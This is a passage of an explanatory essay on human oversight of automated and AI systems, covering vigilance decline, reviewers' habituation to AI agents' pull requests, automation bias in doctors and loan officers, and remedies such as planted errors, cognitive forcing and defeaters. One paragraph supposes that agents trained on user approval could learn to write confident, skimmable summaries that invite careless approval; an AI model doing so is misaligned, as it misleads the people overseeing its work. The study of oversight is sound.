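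As an automated routine improves, the failures left for the operator quickly become rare. The flight simulation had 96 malfunctions an hour. With a routine that catches 87.5% of them, the operator has 12 to deal with every hour. At 99% she has about one an hour, and at 99.9% about one every ten hours. She would then go whole working days without needing to do anything, but have only ten seconds to react when the routine missed a malfunction.

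A more reliable system can easily be safer even when its operator monitors it less well. If the operator caught 80% of the failures in the first case, 2.4 malfunctions an hour would get past both her and the routine. With the 99% routine, only about one would, even if she had stopped watching altogether. But if she has stopped watching, her employer can no longer count on her to catch the last 1%, and she is no more in charge of the process than Frankfurt's driver is in charge of his car once he falls asleep.

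### Do reviewers of AI-written code stop looking?

Software companies and open-source projects now rely on people to review code that AI agents write. An agent submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined how such reviewers change with experience. They took public data on agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, according to how much experience the reviewer had with agents at the time:

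| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviews that approved the change** | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| **Reviews that requested changes** | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| **Comments on specific lines, per review** | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| **Words of comment, per review** | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, while the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. The deciles pool people who did very different numbers of reviews, from ten to more than fifty, so it is safer to compare the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's work. In that comparison, the overall approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

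Approval rates rose for agents' changes but fell for human changes, so reviewers had not simply grown more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues compared the agents' changes with 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human changes and 30.7% of the agents' changes. By June, the rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten points higher. These are monthly totals for a shared pool of reviewers, as too few reviewers had enough data in both periods for Yu and colleagues to follow them individually.

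Reviewers may have become habituated, meaning that after many uneventful reviews they began to approve changes without really looking. Or the agents may have been producing better code, so that reviewers were right to trust them more. Yu and colleagues think the evidence fits habituation better, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about one fewer comment for every two reviews, while those whose approval rate stayed steady commented about as often as before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have approved more changes but inspected each one as thoroughly as before.

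This argument is weak because the number of comments isn't a good measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line of a flawless change has nothing to comment on. Reviewers also often approve a change instead of commenting, so comments should fall wherever approvals rise. The time data are also inconclusive. The median delay between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that delay may be time in a queue, and the data do not show how long anyone spent reading.

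A better argument for habituation is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. If the agents had just improved over the year, the date should have mattered more. The typical pull request did not get shorter either, so smaller changes probably don't explain the rise. But a reviewer's experience and the date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate in a sample where the median person did 17 reviews. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which faults matter. Approval of human changes could have fallen because agents took over the easy jobs and left people the harder ones.

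Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and can't rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified. Testing this would require knowing what share of the submitted changes were defective and how many of those the reviewers approved. Even a rise in missed defects would not prove habituation, since it makes sense to check less when errors become rarer. Evidence of habituation would have to show that reviewers reduced their checking more than the improvement in the code justified. Both explanations could be partly true, since a reviewer may start checking less for good reasons and then relax further through habituation.

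Other evidence about people who supervise agents is mostly descriptive. Mitchell and colleagues draw on developers' accounts of approval fatigue, in which people approve one request after another until they no longer pay close attention. They also cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This evidence shows that people take shortcuts, but not how many errors they miss as a result.

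Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that the problem could reinforce itself, though they do not report a case of it. If a company trains its agents to produce work that users approve, a tired user's careless approval counts as a success. The agents might then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

### Breaks and rotation

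Breaks are the best-supported remedy for lapses within a shift, as Mackworth's and Jenkins's results suggest. The staff time they require depends on the schedule. A half-minute break in every five minutes takes up about a tenth of the working day, whereas alternating half an hour of monitoring with half an hour off requires twice as many people, unless they have other work to do in between. People also do better when they control the pace of the task. Rewards also help, but only briefly.

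Rest breaks, however, are unlikely to reduce trust that has built up over months, because a rested officer still has the same opinion of the scoring system. To address this, Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Neither group tested its proposal. Rotation can also lose useful knowledge, because someone who has worked with a system for a year may know that it handles career breaks badly, and her replacement has to discover that herself.

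### Planted errors

The flight-simulation experiment suggests that people watch a system more carefully when its reliability varies. No bank would make its scoring system worse on purpose, but it could get a similar effect by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for AI agents, with people who miss an error being given a break, a different task or retraining.

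Laboratory results give some reason to expect this to work. People detect more signals when signals are more common, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that those who first practise with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rare. Planted errors also allow immediate feedback, which the loan officer otherwise lacks. In Mackworth's experiments, such feedback reduced or eliminated the decline. If the planted errors resemble real ones, the bank can also find out whether her growing trust has made her miss more errors, which the code-review data could not show.

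The main drawback of planting errors is that people who expect more errors also raise more false alarms. Baddeley and Colquhoun found this in 1969 when they varied the share of signals between 2% and 36%. Suppose planted errors make the officer less reluctant to object, so that her rejection rate returns from 44% to 60% for wrong recommendations and from 2% to 5% for correct ones. If she reads all 40 files, she will catch about one more real error every three days, but she will also reject about one more correct recommendation every day. This is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least three and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection, before counting the time she spends on the planted files.

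The bank also has to make sure that no planted recommendation reaches a real applicant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how well people oversee a system is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance. Employees might then concentrate on spotting the planted recommendations, which helps applicants only if those recommendations resemble the system's real mistakes.

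### Returning the task to the person

An employer can also hand the task back to people from time to time. Parasuraman and colleagues tried this in another experiment with the flight simulation. Three groups of six people did everything by hand for ten minutes, then had one of the three tasks automated for ten minutes, and then took it back. They repeated this cycle four times. Automating one task generally helped them with the others, although the benefit shrank with practice. They performed no worse when they took the task back. They paid only moderate attention to a task while it was automated, and afterwards reported half of the small irregularities in the automated tracking, 40% of those in the monitoring and 25% of those in the fuel management.

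So brief spells of manual work seem to do no harm, at least over an hour or two. The experiment did not test whether these spells make people better at catching failures once the automation is back on. The loan officer would also make more errors by hand. If she is right 85% of the time on her own and the system is right 95% of the time, deciding four files a day herself adds two wrong decisions a week on average. She could avoid most of these errors by looking at the system's recommendation after reaching her own decision, but then she would save no time on those files.

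### Fewer requests for approval

One response to approval fatigue might be to ask people less often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone within set limits, having software check whatever needs no human judgement, and grouping related actions so that the user can review them together. They have not measured the effects of these proposals. The closest experimental support comes from the old vigilance studies, in which people detected fewer signals, and their detection declined faster, when events came in quick succession, even if the proportion of signals stayed the same. People who must approve an action every few seconds may therefore be poor at spotting dangerous ones, however common those are.

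But nobody sees the requests that the software handles alone. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them harmful, and its user catches 40% of the harmful ones, or 0.8 a day. A filter now shows her only the 20 requests it rates riskiest. With more time for each, she catches 80% of the harmful ones she sees. If the filter shows her 90% of the harmful requests, she stops 1.44 a day. If it shows her fewer than half, she stops fewer than 0.8, even though she examines each request much more closely. Grouping actions for review has a similar drawback, because an agent may build on an early mistake for an hour before anyone looks.

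## How suggestions displace a person's own judgement

A loan officer who is well rested and has plenty of time can still refuse the applicant who was on parental leave, because she sees "refuse" on her screen and accepts it before judging the case herself. This is automation bias, which means following an automated cue, or relying on the absence of one, when accessible evidence points the other way. Unlike the complacency that builds up over long monitoring, it can affect the first decision of the day. Researchers once saw it mainly as a problem for people doing several tasks at once, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing only one, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

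### Errors of commission and omission

In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong cue, as the officer does when she refuses the applicant on the system's advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system has not prompted her. For example, if the bank's software usually flags forged payslips, the officer may overlook an obvious forgery because no flag appeared. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues drew this distinction in 1998, in research on airline pilots.

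They had already found a case of commission in 1992, when they put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots who used it followed the recommendation, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Some pilots would evidently have chosen the wrong engine anyway, but the automated advice tripled the rate.

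In 2017, Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

An error counts as automation bias only if the person could have known better. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because a credit agency has confused him with someone else is not biased if nothing in the file contradicts the score. Jovchevski and colleagues treat contradictory evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognize the contradiction with reasonable effort. They apply this to reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only seconds approving targets proposed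 by Lavender, an AI system. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting killings were due to wrongful use or misuse of the system rather than automation bias. By the same reasoning, a loan officer whose bank gives her thirty seconds per file is not showing automation bias when she misses a contradiction she had no time to find.

### Saving effort or trusting too much?

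Mosier and Linda Skitka explain automation bias as a way of saving effort. Finding and weighing information is hard work, so people use the system's cue as a shortcut. On this view, the officer accepts "refuse" because it is already there and reading the letter takes time, whether or not she believes the system is more reliable than her own judgement.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that automation bias and complacency both come from trusting a system more than its performance warrants. People may trust a system because of its reputation or because they have had good experience with it. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human aid. Learning why the automated aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

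These explanations overlap. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes Parasuraman and Manzey's work as an account of how people allocate attention, with people skipping verification especially when they have a lot to think about. Trust may be why they direct their attention elsewhere.

Skitka's own results suggest that the better explanation depends on how hard the contrary evidence is to find. In an early experiment, all the relevant information was in plain view, and participants who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow wrong advice. In a study published in 2000, the information was harder to obtain, and this belief made little difference. So if the officer misses the letter because she would have to open three documents to find it, she is probably saving effort. If the letter is on the screen beside the score and she refuses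 anyway, excessive trust is the more likely explanation.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. The bias also tends to be stronger when the system doesn't show how certain each result is. A bank could therefore show the officer which facts lowered the score without recommending refusal.

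### Never looking, or looking and giving way

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which a person never consults the accessible evidence, from a strong form, in which she consults it but follows the system anyway. The two forms correspond to the two things vigilance does for a person's decisions. An officer with the weak form never becomes aware of the letter, while one with the strong form is aware of it but gives it too little weight.

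The medical students who looked up less information showed the weak form. As an example of the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the estimate in 29 cases, but in the other 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates, it replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

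A sceptic can object that these experts were being rational. If they had little confidence in their own estimates and good experience with the system, it made sense to follow it. For example, when the loan officer and her more accurate system disagree, the system is right 77% of the time. If she always followed it, an experimenter who looked only at the other 23% of disagreements would see a competent person repeatedly giving up correct judgements, yet the officer could not do better without further evidence. On this view, real bias would require someone to follow the system despite being sure it is wrong, and there may be hardly any such people.

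Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is appropriate depends on what the system can do, not on the user's self-confidence. In their example, an officer assessing an applicant with irregular income knows that the system's data has a gap, so his lack of confidence doesn't make it reasonable to follow the score.

In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, players of a trust game decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Each player first judged from the stranger's record whether the stranger would cooperate, and later received advice. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

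The reply is only partly successful. If appropriate trust depends on the system's performance, a single bad outcome can't show that someone trusted it too much. The pathologists made 38 harmful switches but also 29 helpful ones, and a split of that size could easily arise by chance if switching made no difference on average. The 7% figure therefore measures how often switching did harm, but it doesn't establish that the pathologists would have done better to keep their original judgements.

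The irregular-income example is more convincing, because the officer ignores a specific reason to doubt the system about this applicant. It shows that strong automation bias is possible, even in people who lack confidence. But it also suggests a narrower definition than the one Jovchevski and colleagues give, since an officer who sees contrary evidence and reasonably judges the system more likely to be right isn't biased. Klingbeil's experiment shows that people do act against their own firm judgement when they believe the advice comes from an AI. It doesn't show that this was irrational, because participants may have thought an AI could learn more from the stranger's record than they could.

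Few experiments establish what participants knew about the system's weaknesses in the specific case they were judging. Most measure only how much worse people do when the advice is wrong.

### Doctors who receive faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

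Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

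Every physician in the trial had been trained, so it cannot show whether the training helped, only that it did not fully protect them from faulty advice. All of them also worked with AI, so the trial cannot show whether they did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none. Another experiment suggests that faulty advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that 223 health professionals in a simulated diagnostic study were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than at baseline.

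An earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect among radiologists. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

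| | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping radiologists and how much from wrong ones misleading them.

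To separate the two, researchers need to know what people would have answered on their own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer of a language model that cites passages it looks up in medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each cited passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer.

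The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. How they responded to the model depended strongly on whether its citations seemed to support it:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician wrong, model right: adopted the right answer** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
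| **Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer** | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians read the model's evidence, and when it looked irrelevant, they nearly always kept a correct answer. But they often failed to notice when a passage concerned the right disease or drug but didn't show that the model's answer was right. Checking a chatbot's sources therefore protects users only if they can tell whether the sources support its answer.

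The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the physicians to give way. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the model's answer.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberation. They contrast this with offloading a task while continuing to reason, as an accountant does with a calculator. They consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from the weak form of automation bias.

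The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

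The 79.8% figure exaggerates how often the AI displaced people's judgement, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. Access to a faulty AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If it did harm only on the 52.8% of puzzles where people consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). That is still a large effect, equivalent to turning a right answer into a wrong one on roughly a quarter of those puzzles.

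Shaw and Nave also recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. Someone who accepted a wrong answer after reading the AI's explanation carefully and finding it convincing made a mistake but did not surrender. People rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and only 7.3% of the right ones, so they applied at least some scrutiny.

The confidence results are more worrying for self-governance. People with access to the AI were 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers than people without it, but only about 5 points more accurate on average. About half of what the AI told them was wrong. If doubt prompts people to check, unearned confidence makes them less likely to do so.

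Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all. In one they added time pressure, and in another they paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Neither change eliminated the pattern. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less likely to.

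Experiments like these measure how people respond to wrong advice, but the advice is wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in a working system. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, correct AI answers raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong ones lowered it by 14.3. If people behaved the same way whatever the error rate, access to the AI would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 64% of the time. A patient whose doctor follows a wrong answer could still be harmed, but the average gain helps explain why people keep consulting such systems.

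### Why people let wrong suggestions stand

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people, which the International AI Safety Report cites as evidence that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes effort. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a statement of the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, and they scored each participant on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong statement.

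Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they called a statement wrong. As expected, they objected to fewer statements than the other half and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct statements, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). After adjustment for participants' characteristics, accuracy did not differ between the groups. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling correct statements from wrong ones.

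Many of the missed errors had little to do with deference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't understand a rule will accept a wrong figure whether it comes from an AI or a colleague.

Seeing three wrong statements at the start did not make participants more careful afterwards, and seeing three correct ones did not make them more trusting. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect either, though it was only 75 pence.

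Attitudes mattered more. Participants with a negative view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. This is weak grounds for a bank to hire sceptics, because more than half of the scored statements were wrong, which favours people who object readily. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the same people might do more harm than good.

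### Good advice that people ignore

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to avoid or override a system that outperforms human judgement, especially after they see it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues documented it in 2015. An officer who has caught one bad score may start to override good ones, leaving her applicants worse off than if she had kept trusting the system.

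Even people who benefit from AI often reject good advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, there were 61 cases in which physicians who had answered incorrectly failed to adopt the model's correct answer. In only 17 cases, they gave up a correct answer when the model was wrong. Both errors matter, and simply making people more suspicious would reduce the second while increasing the first.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improves physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the results for the study's 50 physicians. Those with access scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with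 conventional resources. The physicians with access left much of the model's potential unused. They may have been averse to relying on it, but they may instead have asked it only about details or failed to recognize which of its answers were better than theirs.

In ordinary practice, doctors may also do more than simply copy what an AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell those specialists' clinical notes from other specialists' notes. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

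This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against automation bias. If the chatbot usually reached the conclusions a doctor would have reached anyway, following it would leave no trace in the notes. The bias shows only when the advice is wrong, and a comparison of all notes could easily miss a few such cases.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the system's suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. An officer who has written "approve" before the score appears has to notice any conflict between the two, and she has at least looked at the file. This should reduce the weak form of automation bias.

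Deciding first does much less against the strong form. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment and the dermatology physicians all made their own judgements first, but they still replaced some correct ones with wrong ones. Neither experiment compared deciding first with seeing the suggestion first, so deciding first may have prevented other errors.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a trial by Everett and colleagues, reports that doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they did. Doctors and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either order. This suggests that a hospital can ask its doctors to judge first without losing the benefit of AI, though the trial gives little evidence about which order protects them better when the AI is wrong.

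Since deciding first saves the officer no time, a bank might require it only for large loans, or for a random sample.

Making people answerable for the result may have a similar effect. Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Being accountable for one of their other tasks did not help, so what people have to account for seems to matter.

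### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people engage with a problem before they can go on. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2021 and found that forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people tended to dislike the versions that worked best, finding them frustrating or cumbersome.

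Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested newer versions with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say how the result would change if one step were different, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

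People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. The assumptions group differed significantly only from the what-if group, and no forcing function differed significantly from having none. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that examining assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the what-if questions may have increased overreliance instead of the other questions reducing it. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, examining assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than in the control group.

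Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful. A bank that asked its officers which prompts to keep might well keep the wrong ones.

Reflection machines, which Haselager and colleagues proposed in 2024 for medical decision support, take the idea further. Such a machine asks the doctor why the decision-support system might have made its recommendation, what else could explain the symptoms and what the doctor may have overlooked. It gives no diagnosis of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines to counter both forms of automation bias, and suggest that language models could adapt the questions to the user's answers.

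People might defer to the reflection machine as well. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is smaller because questions, unlike recommendations, aren't correct or incorrect. But questions also direct attention. If the machine gives the loan officer three good questions about an applicant's debts and none about career breaks, she may feel sure that she has considered everything. The machine would then have caused an error of omission, which it was meant to prevent.

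Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection needs time, and that mandatory questions can become a routine that people click through. They hope that unpredictable follow-up questions will prevent this, but they report no experiment in which a reflection machine reduced the number of wrong recommendations that people followed. Ghosh and colleagues tested simpler prompts, but their results are still a reason for caution.

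### Explanations and reasons for doubt

The evidence mostly suggests that people don't catch more errors when a system explains itself. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Chanda and colleagues mention a study in which citations increased people's trust in an AI's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

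People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence and not examine it, which would fit the results for physicians who saw citations. But those physicians also resisted 23 of 25 wrong answers when the citations looked irrelevant, so an explanation can help if it makes a mistake easy to see. Still, a system produces its explanation to support its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

Defeaters do the opposite by giving the user reasons to doubt. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed in 2025 that designers build them into decision-support systems. An undercutting defeater concerns the reliability of the data or the system. For example, the officer might learn that the system has seen few applicants with career breaks. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as the letter confirming that the applicant is back on full salary.

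Jovchevski and colleagues consider rebutting defeaters better suited to automation bias. These defeaters show contrary evidence to someone who would not have looked for it, which should help with the weak form of the bias. Their effect on the strong form is less certain, because a person with that form already has such evidence and discounts it. An undercutting defeater might work better for her because it directly addresses her trust in the system.

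Too many defeaters would leave the user with most of the work, or lead her to ignore them. A designer also has to know where the doubts are. If the bank's software could reliably find the letter and understand it, it would be better to correct the score than to present a defeater.

No study described here tests defeaters under that name, but *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* comes close. In this randomized trial, 72 physicians trained to use AI assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this additional information scored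 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging of the newer results, though the interval includes quite small effects. Because the physicians received the general figure and the individual warnings together, the trial can't show which helped. The warnings also gave the physicians new information, so they may have scored higher because they had a second opinion rather than because they thought harder about the first.

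The method depends on the other models detecting the first one's errors. They may easily detect errors that researchers planted, but language models can also share mistakes, for example because they were trained on similar texts. When they do, a green light beside a wrong diagnosis could make a doctor less likely to question it than no light at all.

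## Who is answerable when vigilance lapses

A loan officer who never opens the letter about parental leave does not decide to treat the applicant unfairly, because the letter never enters her mind. People usually blame others for what they chose, intended or knowingly risked, and none of these applies to her. Yet an applicant who could have repaid has lost her loan, and it seems too easy to say that nobody did anything wrong.

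Philosophers call this kind of failure an unwitting omission. The person fails to do something she ought to do and is unaware of it the whole time. Murray and Vargas developed their account of vigilance to explain when people are to blame for such omissions.

### Randy and Faye

Randy is about to leave home for the office when Al calls to say they are out of bourbon. Randy's usual route passes a liquor store, so he says he will buy some. On the way he starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and he remembers the bourbon only when he arrives at work. Al will blame him, and most people would think that fair.

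Faye is broke and has just lost her job. She walks past a shop. If she had gone in, she would have been its millionth customer and won a large cash prize. Her family badly needs the money, but she could not tell from the street that she would win it. Nobody would blame her, although going in would have been as easy for her as buying bourbon was for Randy.

Murray and Vargas hold that Randy is to blame because he had the capacity to remember at the right time and it was reasonable to demand that he use it, since he had made a promise he was well able to keep. Faye is presumably as vigilant as Randy in general, but in her circumstances she had no chance to use that vigilance, because she never had the information about the prize and was never in a position to get it. Randy had the information he needed, and could have made himself more likely to recall it by writing a note.

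A demand can be unreasonable for at least two reasons. First, the person may have good grounds for refusing the role. Someone who is terrible at navigating can object if his friends expect him to guide them round a foreign city and then blame him for getting lost. Second, circumstances may defeat an ability the person normally has, as when someone forces a good navigator at gunpoint to lead the group down a blind alley.

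If the demand is reasonable and the person still fails, Murray and Vargas think others must either blame him or expect less of him in future. This applies to employers too. If even the most careful officer catches only 60% of wrong recommendations, the bank shouldn't blame her for missing the other 40%, but it has to stop counting on her to catch them.

It also matters whether people are expected to make an effort or to detect what is relevant. In *Responsibility and Vigilance*, Murray measures vigilance by the effort a person devotes to being aware of what matters and acting on it. A driver owes little vigilance on a straight, empty highway and much more on a crowded city street at night. On this measure, an officer who reads the letter attentively but fails to see what it implies may have done all that anyone could ask. Murray and Vargas later define appropriate vigilance more strictly,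 as a degree at which the person will detect what is relevant. The earlier measure seems fairer to people who review many cases, since even careful reviewers miss some errors.

### Earlier choices, lack of care, or no blame at all

A rival approach traces blame back to an earlier choice. A very drunk driver may have no real control over the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he had control when he started drinking. Tracing works less well in a case Murray uses in *The Place of the Trace*, where a ship's captain slips into a daydream on a familiar route and hits some rocks. She seems responsible, although she never chose to daydream or to do anything likely to cause it. Matt King adds that tracing can lead to a regress. If the driver was also unaware of the risk when he ordered his drinks, that decision was negligent too, and its blameworthiness has to come from somewhere else.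 Murray replies that at least one kind of negligence can't be explained without tracing.

Tracing would explain why the loan officer is to blame if she had decided in January to stop opening files. It less easily explains why she is to blame if she gradually stopped over months without ever deciding to, which is how vigilance often lapses.

Other philosophers think people are to blame for omissions that show a lack of care. This view fits an officer who reads the files of wealthy applicants closely and skims the rest. But people also forget things they care about deeply. In Murray's example, a father forgets to take his daughter to daycare. A single missed letter is therefore weak evidence of indifference, though a pattern of them may be stronger.

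Sceptics such as Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman doubt that people are responsible in many of these cases. If blame requires control, control requires awareness, and the person did not lack care, there seems to be nothing to blame her for. Murray considers scepticism a last resort because the drunk driver so clearly seems responsible, but he admits that this doesn't refute it. He also points out that a society could give up moral blame and keep legal penalties. A sceptical bank could likewise compensate the applicant and retrain the officer.

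Murray and Vargas have to defend their own view against an objection from George Sher. Saying that Randy "should have known" seems to explain one failure by pointing to another, without connecting either to Randy himself. They answer that the failure involves a capacity of his, shaped by his own values, knowledge and experience. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a capacity should count against someone on the one occasion when it didn't work.

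### The objection from luck

Luck makes that question harder. Suppose the officer has read hundreds of files with the same care. On Monday the word "leave" reminds her of her resolution to look twice at career breaks, and on Tuesday it doesn't. The difference may be due to brain processes that she can't observe or control. If so, missing Tuesday's letter looks like bad luck, and Murray and Vargas themselves excuse Faye because winning the prize would have been a matter of luck.

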